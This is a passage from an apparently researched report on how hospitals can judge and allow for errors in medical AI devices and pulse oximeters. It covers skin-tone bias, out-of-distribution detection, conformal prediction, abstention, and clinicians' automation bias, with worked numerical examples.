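The study has limits. Critically ill people often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the error, and the five models were cheap home devices. But earlier studies could be more misleading. Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, reviewed 18 prospective clinical studies, nine of which reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of those nine had 400 participants, but only one had dark skin, so a doctor who used that study to estimate q for dark-skinned patients would have been relying on one person's data.

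### Why doctors can't simply subtract a point

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations* (2021) warned clinicians about the problem but did not offer a correction. It advised them to treat each reading as an estimate, since a reading of 90% could mean a true oxygen saturation anywhere from 86% to 94%. It also advised them to check the accuracy of the particular brand and, where possible, to base decisions on trends rather than fixed cut-offs.

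That range is much wider than the average effect of skin tone, so subtracting a point would still leave a doctor unsure about any one patient. The size of the error also varies with the model, the patient's skin tone and the true oxygen level, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. All five models in the English study read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Subtracting a point from every dark-skinned patient's reading could therefore make high readings less accurate. Few wards own a spectrophotometer to measure skin tone, and a patient's recorded ethnicity is a poor substitute. Martin and colleagues concluded that their results could not support a single rule for clinicians. They too recommended looking at trends and other clinical information.

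Watching the trend helps when a device's error is constant, because the error cancels out. If an oximeter reads 1.5 points too high on both Monday and Tuesday, the drop it shows is still correct. The error in the English study was not constant. A device that reads too low at the top of the scale and too high at the bottom will show a smaller fall than the patient has had.

Other signs can be unreliable too. The FDA's advice to patients listed bluish colouring of the face, lips or nails first among the signs of low oxygen, but RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, pointed out that dark skin can hide it. This sign may be less useful for the patients who most need a second source of information.

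A falsely normal reading can have serious consequences. In HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), Thomas Valley, a critical care doctor who co-wrote an editorial on the English study, said such a reading might lead an ambulance crew to leave a patient at home or a doctor to withhold steroids from someone with COVID-19. Valley and colleagues still wanted doctors to keep using oximeters while understanding their limits. This is sensible because the usual alternative is drawing blood from an artery, which nobody can do continuously at home.

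Doctors can also fail to discount a reading when another test uses it. Sleep clinics use oximeters to count interruptions in breathing. According to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), researchers at Mass General Brigham found that scoring based on oxygen identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in White participants. A doctor who sees only the final severity score may not think to question the oxygen readings behind it.

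### Correcting the device instead

Manufacturers and regulators can improve the device itself, which a doctor at the bedside can't do. Engineers at Tufts University have built an experimental oximeter, ChromaSense, that measures the wearer's skin tone and adjusts its light and calculation, according to Infobae's *Oxímetro de pulso experimental preciso independientemente del tono de piel, según investigadores* (2026). Philips (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared a new sensor whose accuracy differed by less than 0.5% between people with light and dark skin. This is the company's own figure, from studies that lowered participants' oxygen under controlled conditions. It may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because Martin's team found that the industry's usual measure of overall accuracy barely reflects differences in skin tone that matter to patients.

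The FDA's existing guidance recommends that a manufacturer test an oximeter on at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the participants if that is more. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the FDA's draft replacement, recommends testing each model on 150 or more people with a wide range of skin tones. If a model performed comparably across skin tones, its manufacturer could state this on the label, and the FDA would publish a list of such models. The instructions would include a warning that skin pigmentation can affect readings.

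Martin and colleagues thought the draft still too lenient because it would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones, about as large as the worst they had measured. The guidance also remains a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for the agency in fiscal year 2027, while guidance on AI-enabled devices is in the top tier. More than five years after the first warning, clinicians are still allowing for a known error themselves. A hospital that asks its doctors to discount an AI device's output "for now" should set a deadline for measuring or fixing the error.

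### "Appropriate confidence" in the NHS

The NHS has tried to describe how clinicians should make such allowances for AI. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* draws on interviews and earlier research. Its central idea is that clinicians should judge how much confidence is appropriate for each patient and each decision. A doctor can have high confidence in a device overall but low confidence in a particular output.

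The guidance gives two reasons why this is harder with AI than with a laboratory test. A laboratory test's error rate is fairly steady across broad groups of patients, but an AI device's accuracy can drop sharply near the limits of what it was built for. Engineers call this brittleness. The device may also fail on cases that doctors find easy, so doctors can't assume its output is reliable because a case looks straightforward. Yet AI can find patterns that doctors miss, so an output that contradicts the doctor may be right. In the terms used above, q varies from patient to patient, often for reasons the doctor can't see.

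Interviewees suggested treating the output like the opinion of an outside specialist who has seen only some of the patient's information. In one example, a device rates a man's risk of prostate cancer as high, but he takes an unusual drug that may change how his prostate looks on a scan. The doctor knows about the drug, so they can give the output less weight.

If the device has already used the patient's age, a doctor who raises the prior because of age and then multiplies by the device's likelihood ratio may count the same evidence twice. To avoid this, the doctor has to know what information the device used.

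The guidance itself shows how easy it is to get these numbers wrong. It gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer a false-positive rate of 75% and a false-negative rate of 15%. In the formula above, those figures yield a positive likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.75, or 1.1, which would make a raised result almost worthless. The 75% is probably the share of raised results that turn out not to be cancer, a different quantity that depends on how common the disease is. If this confusion can get into a training document, a busy clinician may well make the same mistake. Even clinicians who get the numbers right may not be able to discount a machine's answer once they have seen it.

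### Showing the uncertainty with each output

A device could help clinicians judge how far to trust its output by stating how certain it is. Health Education England describes a chest X-ray product that reports pneumonia as "high probability" or "low probability" instead of just naming the disease. It also describes software that would warn the user when an image is unlike the training data, such as an X-ray of someone who has had part of a lung removed. Another proposal is for the device to list the information it used. A family doctor who sees "benign" for a mole on a high-risk patient could then tell whether the device had taken that risk into account.

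A stated probability helps only if it is well calibrated, and the probabilities neural networks give often are not. The guidance therefore recommends testing calibration on a separate group of patients, and showing that it is good, before clinicians rely on the probabilities. Even then, a device can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when a patient is far outside its training data, so its stated certainty is least dependable for unusual patients, whose doctors need it most.

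The device's output may also reflect the wrong prior. Collections of old images often contain a higher proportion of rare-disease cases than a clinic would see. Suppose half of the patients in a device's training data were ill, and it gives a new patient an 80% chance of illness. The odds have gone from even to 4 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of about 31%.

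Explaining an output is a poor substitute for measuring its uncertainty. Some products explain a result by colouring the parts of the image that most influenced it. In the guidance's example, a device for detecting collapsed lungs highlights the same regions in most patients, whether or not a lung has collapsed. Such a map may suggest that the device generally uses sensible parts of the image, but it gives the doctor no reason to trust or doubt a particular result.

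The people interviewed also disagreed about what they wanted to see. Some always valued more context. Others preferred a definite recommendation, or none at all when the device's uncertainty was too high.

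## Whether a poor match can be recognised before the output is used

If a hospital knew which patients its device would fail on, it could withhold the device from those patients, check the outputs for them, or give those outputs less weight, without changing anyone else's care. Partial knowledge helps much less, as in the earlier example where a demographic label identified only half of the patients the device would fail on.

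A warning of a poor match can come from the device's label, the patient's image or record, or the confidence reported with the device's output. A hospital can read the label before buying the device and examine an image before the device runs, but it sees the reported confidence only afterwards.

### What the label can tell a doctor

A label can quickly reveal an obvious mismatch, such as a device for adults being considered for a child. Windecker's review showed that manufacturers publish little about the patients in their studies, which makes subtler mismatches harder to find.

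Fuller labels might not help much. In the Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman doubts that doctors would consult a description of the training data for every patient, since they often ignore drug labels. A manufacturer might also write the description with its competitors in mind, or withhold it because it fears public criticism over a lack of diversity in the data. Even a complete description would cover groups of patients rather than individual images.

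### Digital Similarity Analysis

Coleman therefore proposes comparing the images themselves, a method called Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA). Before running the AI device, a hospital would submit the patient's scan to separate software, which would compare it with the images the manufacturer used to train and test the device. The software would look for signs that the scan is of the same general kind as those images, not for an identical one.

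Engineers already have algorithms for parts of this task. The Structural Similarity Index Measure compares properties such as brightness and contrast. The Scale-Invariant Feature Transform finds the same feature in two images even if one is larger or rotated. Fréchet Radiomic Distance, which its developers designed for radiology, can pick out the main features that differ between two sets of images. DSA would combine such measurements into one score with four parts:

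1. how similar the scan is to the training images as a whole
2. what percentage of the training images are highly similar to it
3. how similar it is to the testing images as a whole
4. how similar it is to the single testing image that resembles it most.

The parts of the score can give different results. If half of the training images show infants and half show adults, a ten-year-old's scan may be close to the average of the collection but unlike any image in it. The second part of the score would detect this mismatch, but the first would not.

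Coleman would give the testing images more weight, because the manufacturer used them to measure how well the device performs. How much a training image affected the device depends on the learning rate and on how many times the algorithm went through the data, which only the manufacturer knows. Whether a doctor gets a warning can depend on the weights. For example, a scan might score 0.8 and 0.7 on the two training parts and 0.3 and 0.4 on the two testing parts, with software that warns the doctor when the weighted average is below 0.5. With equal weights the average is 0.55, so the doctor gets no warning. If the testing parts count double, the average is 0.48 and the software warns the doctor.

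The manufacturer could run the software, or an outside vendor could run it in a private cloud that complies with US health-privacy law. Hospitals would upload scans, and the manufacturer could keep its training images confidential. Coleman expects a standard product to cost less than a custom project at each hospital, which would especially help rural hospitals. Manufacturers would have a reason to offer it because it could reassure buyers.

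Coleman offers no threshold for calling a scan an outlier and says researchers would have to find one by experiment once somebody has built DSA. There is also no evidence yet that an outlier result predicts a wrong output, and a warning is of little use to a doctor unless the device makes more mistakes on the scans that trigger it. Coleman suggests a pilot at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs 1,380 facilities across the United States. A pilot there could test the idea on many scanners, but on few women and almost no children.

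The score also doesn't reflect whether the device read the testing images correctly. If a patient's scan closely resembled a testing image that the device misread, the resemblance would still count in the device's favour. Manufacturers know which testing images their devices misread, so they could correct this by comparing each new scan with those images separately.

### Distance in feature space

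Existing software can flag an input that is unlike the data a device was built on, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a chest X-ray model with such a detector, which should catch mistakes such as someone uploading an X-ray of a limb. The detector uses the model's highest predicted probability, two other measures of how decisive its scores are, and the image's distance from the training images in *feature space*.

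Before a neural network gives an answer, it reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features. Two images with similar lists are close together in feature space. The detector calculates the average list for the training images and measures how far a new image is from it. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's list of features, μ is the training average, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose there are only two features, and they vary independently. Among the training images, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A new scan has values of 16 and 60, so it is three standard deviations from the first average and one from the second. D² is 3² + 1² = 10, so D is about 3.2. If both features follow a bell curve,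 fewer than 1% of training images are that far from the average, so a detector that flags the most extreme 1% would flag this scan.

DSA would use general image algorithms so that manufacturers need not reveal how their devices extract features. A feature-space detector uses the device's own features, so the manufacturer usually has to build it in. DSA may warn about differences that don't affect the device, such as a text label in the corner of a scan. A feature-space detector may miss a difference that the network discarded before producing its answer, even if that difference made the answer wrong.

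### Which differences a detector finds

Detectors do best when the mismatch is obvious. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested one detector on several kinds of unfamiliar scan. The detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar scan as stranger than a random familiar one.

| How the unfamiliar scans differed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different organ | 1.00 |
| Different type of scan | 0.94 |
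| Altered image, such as motion or noise | 0.91 |
| Different population | 0.70 |
| Different diagnosis | 0.68 |

A technician would probably notice a scan of the wrong organ without any software. A hospital that doubts an authorised device is more likely to worry that its patients are different, and the detector was much weaker at recognising this. Its AUROC was 0.81 for children's brain scans and 0.60 for brain scans from Africa. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width and the hospital accepts warnings on 5% of familiar scans, the detector would warn about roughly a third of the children's scans but only a tenth of the African ones. Its AUROC was also low for reduced image resolution, at 0.62, although it detected motion perfectly.

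Changes in scanner settings can be even harder to detect. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested models that predict how long patients will survive, using scans that differed in pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or tube current. The models generally ranked patients' survival less accurately when the settings changed, though the loss was modest for overall survival. Two standard detectors had average AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.47, so they tended to score the changed scans as more familiar than the original ones. Another detector, HazardDev, was more robust on average. A hospital therefore can't assume that a detector that works for one kind of device will work for another.

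*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) reports that an earlier competition, the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, found no detection method robust enough for immediate clinical use. These tests mostly measure whether a detector recognises unfamiliar scans, which is easier than recognising the scans a device will misread. A device may read an unfamiliar scan correctly, or miss a faint tumour on an ordinary one.

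### The device's own confidence

Many devices already compute a probability, so using it as a warning takes almost no extra work. But this probability is least dependable for unusual patients. A network typically computes a raw score z and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If an unusual scan happens to produce a score of 6, the device reports a probability of 99.8%, whether or not the training data contained a similar scan.

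For language models, a further problem is that the confidence they report may be a poor guide to whether they are right. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) summarises recent measurements showing this in medical models, and attributes it to the training that makes such models useful, which raises accuracy but inflates confidence. A model that writes its answer as text also computes the probability of the next piece of text, not the probability of a diagnosis.

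Tang and Chen built a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer instead. In three of four kinds of task, the gap between the probabilities it assigned and how often it was right was 9 to 126 times smaller than for a text-writing model trained on the same images. Its accuracy was about the same, except in counting cells, where it was worse. The tests used held-out images from datasets the team had selected, so they don't show that the model would remain better calibrated at a new hospital. Tang and Chen do not claim that it is ready for clinical use.

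### Whether language models know when to abstain

A model could also decline to answer when it lacks the information it needs. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical question banks. The researchers used another AI model to delete the most important fact from each question and added "abstain" to the possible answers. Offering this option raised the models' measured uncertainty far more than deleting the fact did. A careful doctor would be more affected by the missing fact, since its absence is what makes the question unanswerable.

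The team then asked human annotators about a small sample of answers from the Qwen family of models. Of 49 questions with a deleted fact, the annotators judged that a clinician should abstain on 38. The models abstained on seven, five of which were among the 38. Their precision, the share of their abstentions that were justified, was therefore 71%, and their recall, the share of justified abstentions that they made, was 13%.

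Abstaining was right for 78% of the questions, so someone who picked seven at random would have been right about 5.4 times on average. The models' 71% is therefore no evidence that they could tell which questions to avoid, though the sample is too small to rule out some ability. The Qwen models are older and weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which may do better, but Machcha and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Letting the Qwen models reason at length before answering made them abstain slightly less often.

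### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It chooses the sets so that a stated share of them, such as 90%, contain the right answer. This share is the *coverage*. Suppose that a hospital wants 90% coverage from a device that gives each patient a probability of being ill:

1. It collects 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the manufacturer did not use to train the device. For each one, it subtracts the probability that the device gave to the correct answer from 1. An ill patient to whom the device gave an 80% chance of illness scores 0.20.
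2. It sorts the 99 scores and finds the 90th smallest. The rank comes from (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose that this score is 0.70.
3. For each new patient, it keeps every answer that would score 0.70 or less, which means every answer to which the device gives a probability of at least 30%.

A new patient with an 80% chance of illness gets the set "ill", while one with a 60% chance gets "ill or healthy", because both answers then have a probability above 30%.

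This works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the hospital ranks their score with the other 99. The score therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90 places, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the device is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor device produces more sets with several answers.

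That is also why the guarantee can be of little use. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that a device answering a yes-or-no question could reach 90% coverage in different ways. It might give a single correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and a single wrong answer for 10%. Or it might give both answers for 90% and a single wrong answer for the rest, which would help nobody. Having more possible answers doesn't solve this. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the answers several experts had given for the same cell images, and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones.

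### Why the guarantee lapses

The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the ones the hospital used to set the threshold. Suppose a new scanner makes the device less certain of the right answers, so only 75% of patients now score 0.70 or less. Coverage then falls to 75%, although the software still reports it as 90%.

A change in how common the disease is can have the same effect, even if the images look no different. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 94% of healthy patients and 54% of ill ones. If 10% of patients are ill, overall coverage is 0.90 × 94% + 0.10 × 54% = 90%. At a specialist clinic where 40% are ill, coverage falls to 78%.

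Coverage of 90% overall doesn't guarantee 90% for every kind of patient. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where 95% of patients are White and 5% are Black. Coverage could be 92% for the White patients and 62% for the Black patients, and the overall guarantee would still hold. In their test on images of skin lesions, coverage was above the target for harmless moles and below it for melanoma.

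This problem was extreme in the largest recent test. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in hospital from 106,488 intensive-care records at 82 US hospitals. They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record, because hospitals differ in what they measure. For one model, overall coverage was 89.5%, almost exactly on target, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the sets could miss most deaths and still be right about nine times in ten.

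The team could correct this by setting separate thresholds for each outcome and level of predicted risk. The sets then included death for 90.8% of those who died, but 63.7% of all patients got a set containing both survival and death. These sets reflected the software's uncertainty more accurately but gave no answer for most patients.

You and colleagues also found that figures pooled across hospitals can mislead, because coverage that is too high at one hospital cancels out coverage that is too low at another. In the pooled data, setting separate thresholds according to which measurement was missing appeared to improve coverage for all three of their models. When they assessed each hospital separately, the improvement shrank for two models and disappeared for the third. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for the coverage at each test site as well as the average.

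### Tests on new data

*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* tested software that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The software gives a set of possible grades for each image, and the target was for 90% of the sets to include the correct grade. With one network, 90.5% did so on held-out images from the dataset used to develop it, but only 65.7% did on images from a different dataset. Three other ways of building the sets reached 67% to 77% on the different dataset with the same network. A second network did better there but still fell short of the target with every method.

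Statistical corrections for differences between patients don't always restore coverage. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* used a model from one group of patients to sort pancreatic cancers into subtypes in another. All four methods, including one that tried to correct for differences between the groups, had coverage of about 85% or less, against a target of 95%. Most patients still got a single answer, so a doctor would have had little sign that anything was wrong.

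The worst result comes from a weak study, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026). Eniolade trained five models on 400 patients in India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease, and tested them on 97 hospital patients in Boston. Coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%. Seven of the 24 measurements were missing for everyone in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India, and the models ranked the Boston patients hardly better than chance. No hospital should use a model this way, but the study shows that a conformal method can fail without warning, since one model gave every Boston patient a single answer and was wrong about 76% of them.

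A system can also respond to changed data by answering fewer cases, as it should, and still be wrong more often on those it answers. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes a tool that uses *selective prediction*, answering only when it is sufficiently sure. On images like those used to develop it, the tool answered 32% of cases, with 97.9% accuracy. On images from a different kind of device, it answered only 11.5%, and its accuracy on those fell to 93.0%.

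### Recalibrating on local patients

A hospital can restore the guarantee by resetting the threshold on its own patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, but coverage fell below target on images from two others. When they reset the threshold on 1,000 images from the new clinics, coverage returned to its target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* also reset the threshold, using 1,000 blood cell images from an outside dataset, and coverage on another 1,000 images from that dataset was 90.2% against a target of 90%.

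Coverage depends more on luck when the threshold is based on fewer patients. A threshold based on 99 patients gives 90% coverage on average, but the true figure at any one hospital could easily be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. The invented hospital, with 50 patients a week, would need 20 weeks to collect that many. A separate guarantee for ill patients would need ten times as many patients for the same precision, because only one in ten is ill.

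The hospital also has to know every patient's true diagnosis. Local validation would require the same data, so conformal prediction doesn't spare the hospital the work of testing the device. It also doesn't show a doctor that a particular patient is unusual, because its guarantee holds on average across the hospital's patients and can fail for the ones the doctor is worried about.

### How many errors a warning can catch

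Even a useful warning misses most errors if it covers few patients. Suppose software flags 5% of the invented device's patients, and the device is wrong for 30% of those patients and 10% of the rest.

| Per 1,000 patients | Patients | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 50 | 15 |
| Without a warning | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 |

About 86% of the errors (95 of 110) occur in patients without a warning. Even if the hospital had a perfect check for every patient with a warning, it would still have 95 wrong outputs. If it instead withheld the device from the 50 patients with a warning, its doctors, who misjudge 20% of patients, would make 10 errors where the device made 15, and the total would fall only to 105.

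However, the information matters a great deal for the patient with the warning. The hospital would see an error rate of 30% if the device had failed on two thirds of these patients. If the device flags one of them as ill, the chance of illness is about 21% instead of 50%.

The hospital could catch more errors by making the software more sensitive. Suppose it then warns about 200 patients and the device is wrong about 36 of them (18%). A perfect check would remove all 36 errors. But withholding the device would now add four errors, because doctors working without it would be wrong about 40 of the 200. A hospital that uses warnings to decide whom to check can therefore set a lower threshold for warnings than one that uses them to withhold the device, as long as it has the staff for the extra checks.

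A hospital could fairly easily test whether warnings predict errors in its own device by running the warning software and the device on 1,000 past patients with known diagnoses, then comparing the error rates of patients with and without warnings. If 50 patients had warnings and the true error rate for such patients was 30%, the hospital would usually measure a rate between 17% and 43%, which is enough to distinguish them from the other patients, whose rate is 10%. It should also look at the patients without a warning, because in the invented example the absence of a warning lowers the chance of a wrong output only from 11% to 10%.

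## What clinicians do when an AI output is wrong, doubtful or withheld

A warning that a patient's scan is unusual helps the patient only if a clinician acts on it. The calculations for the invented device depended on three assumptions: that doctors read scans as well as ever without its output, that a doctor who checks its output forms an independent opinion, and that a doctor who doubts its output can discount it by the right amount. Researchers have tested each assumption, mostly on written cases or archived scans.

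### When the AI abstains

Developers usually estimate the benefit of selective prediction with a simulation. They collect the AI's answers and doctors' unaided answers to the same cases, then use the doctors' answers wherever the AI would have abstained. The estimate is right only if doctors who learn that the AI has abstained decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

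The cases came from 45 patients admitted to hospital with acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes, each with its own standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so each case required three decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to decide the right answers. The AI used the chest X-ray and health record to score each cause from 0 to 100, with high scores meaning the cause was likely.

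Each clinician worked through nine cases online, the first three before the survey introduced the AI. The other six came with AI scores, and three of those included at least one score that was probably wrong. The survey randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw a message in place of the suspect scores, saying that the model deferred to them. Before continuing, they had to confirm that the message meant the AI might or might not suspect the condition and they should decide for themselves.

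The researchers then compared decisions about the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong:

| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and to miss more needed ones. When the AI abstained, clinicians no longer gave the extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more needed ones. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. The recovery in accuracy is less certain, because the paper compares each AI group with the clinicians' unaided decisions and reports no direct test of the difference between 55% and 50%. Jabbour and colleagues add that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

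Some clinicians may have taken the missing output to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the instructions. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. If the second explanation is right, abstaining might do less harm in a device that looks for a single disease, since no other scores would be left to distract the doctor. An earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) fits this. In a wildlife conservation task where the AI showed either everything or nothing, abstaining reduced the harm from its mistakes.

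Clinicians who had used a decision support tool before seemed less affected. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments went from 35% without AI to 37% when it abstained, and accuracy was 61% in both conditions. Among the 181 who had not, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. The study was too small to test this difference formally, and the experienced group also included more men, more older people and more physicians. Being a physician did not by itself prevent the effect, since missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

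The study has other limits. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and most people finished the survey in about 20 minutes. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to later mistakes. Most importantly, the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so that they could measure how clinicians react to abstention without the effects of a poor detector. They hid 28 of 135 scores, and only about 10% of the hidden scores were right. A hospital wouldn't know the diagnoses in advance. The detectors described earlier would leave many wrong outputs on the screen and hide many right ones, so abstaining would prevent fewer errors than in the study, and clinicians would still see the message that seemed to make them undertreat.

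### A device that abstains and a device that isn't there

The 62% comes from clinicians who had not yet seen the AI, so it is the best available guide to a hospital that never installs the device. Nothing in the experiment suggests that doctors at such a hospital would miss more illness than they do now. The 42% applies to a hospital that installs a device and tells clinicians when its answer is being withheld.

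This changes the earlier calculation for the invented device. Suppose an abstention message raises the share of ill patients the doctors miss by the same 11 points, from 20% to 31%, and doesn't change their false alarms. If the device abstained on 1,000 patients, the doctors would miss 31 ill patients. With the device's output, they would miss 10 if it works and 40 if it has failed. Abstaining therefore reduces missed illness only if the chance of failure is above 70%, up from one in three before. The threshold for false alarms is still one in three, so between those two figures abstaining would lead to more missed patients but fewer false alarms. The effect on an ordinary scan may be smaller, because the 11 points come from unusually difficult decisions.

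The abstention effect undermines selective deployment less. In the earlier example, the device failed for a group of 200 patients, and withholding it from them cut the total missed from 16 to 12. With the abstention effect, the total would be about 14, still fewer than the 16 missed when everyone got the device. The hospital might avoid the effect altogether by sending those patients' scans to a separate reading list that the device doesn't process. Doctors would then see no message and have less reason to mistake a missing flag for an all-clear. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

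They also did not study doctors who lose a device after years of using it. Doctors who have had little practice without the device may be less accurate, at least for a while, than colleagues who never had it. A hospital that switches off a trusted device should therefore measure its doctors' unaided performance before assuming that they are as accurate as they were before the device was introduced.

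### Whether a checking doctor stays independent

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in an experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

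| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions probably improved the radiologists' ratings of the other mammograms. The study also didn't use a real product, and users would probably stop trusting a device that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. Still, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

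*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, tested nine readers with and without an AI as they looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. On some of these scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. There were apparently only three readers at each level, so this is weak evidence that the AI's mistakes don't sway experts, particularly as they did sway the mammography experts.

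Suppose the invented hospital confirms each flag with a doctor's reading. With a working device and independent doctors, 18 false alarms per 1,000 patients would get through. If the doctors abandoned correct rejections as often as the inexperienced aneurysm readers did, 63 would. With a failed device, the same deference would raise false alarms from 72 to 254. The hospital would do just as many checks, but they would stop far fewer false alarms. If the doctors deferred as readily to true flags, they would miss fewer ill patients, 17 instead of 28 with a working device, but only because they would accept more of the device's flags, right or wrong.

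Wrong advice from a person can have the same effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. A second radiologist who sees a colleague's opinion first is therefore not an independent check either.

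A doctor's recorded reading may also fail to show how much the device influenced them. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee had put the breast image in the right BI-RADS category. In 19.4% of these cases, the trainee changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. An audit that compared only the categories would have missed most of this. A department that wants to know whether its checks work should record both what the doctor saw and what they decided to do for the patient.

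Doctors can also become more certain without looking again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, it was sometimes because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI over their first judgement. So a doctor who confidently agrees with the device may just be repeating its output.

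It is harder to tell how often this happens in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) used hospital records on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and found that radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results and 97.2% of its negative ones. These figures don't show whether radiologists who agreed had looked for themselves or merely gone along with the AI, and the positive results they overruled were not necessarily wrong.

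A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied the AI's output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot collected information from some patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier trained to tell the doctors' notes on those patients from their notes on others did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. These results are reassuring about wholesale copying, but they are weaker evidence that doctors would catch an error, because the trial was not built around known mistakes and doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same results.

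### Training, explanations and answering first

Hospitals often respond to automation bias by training their staff. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

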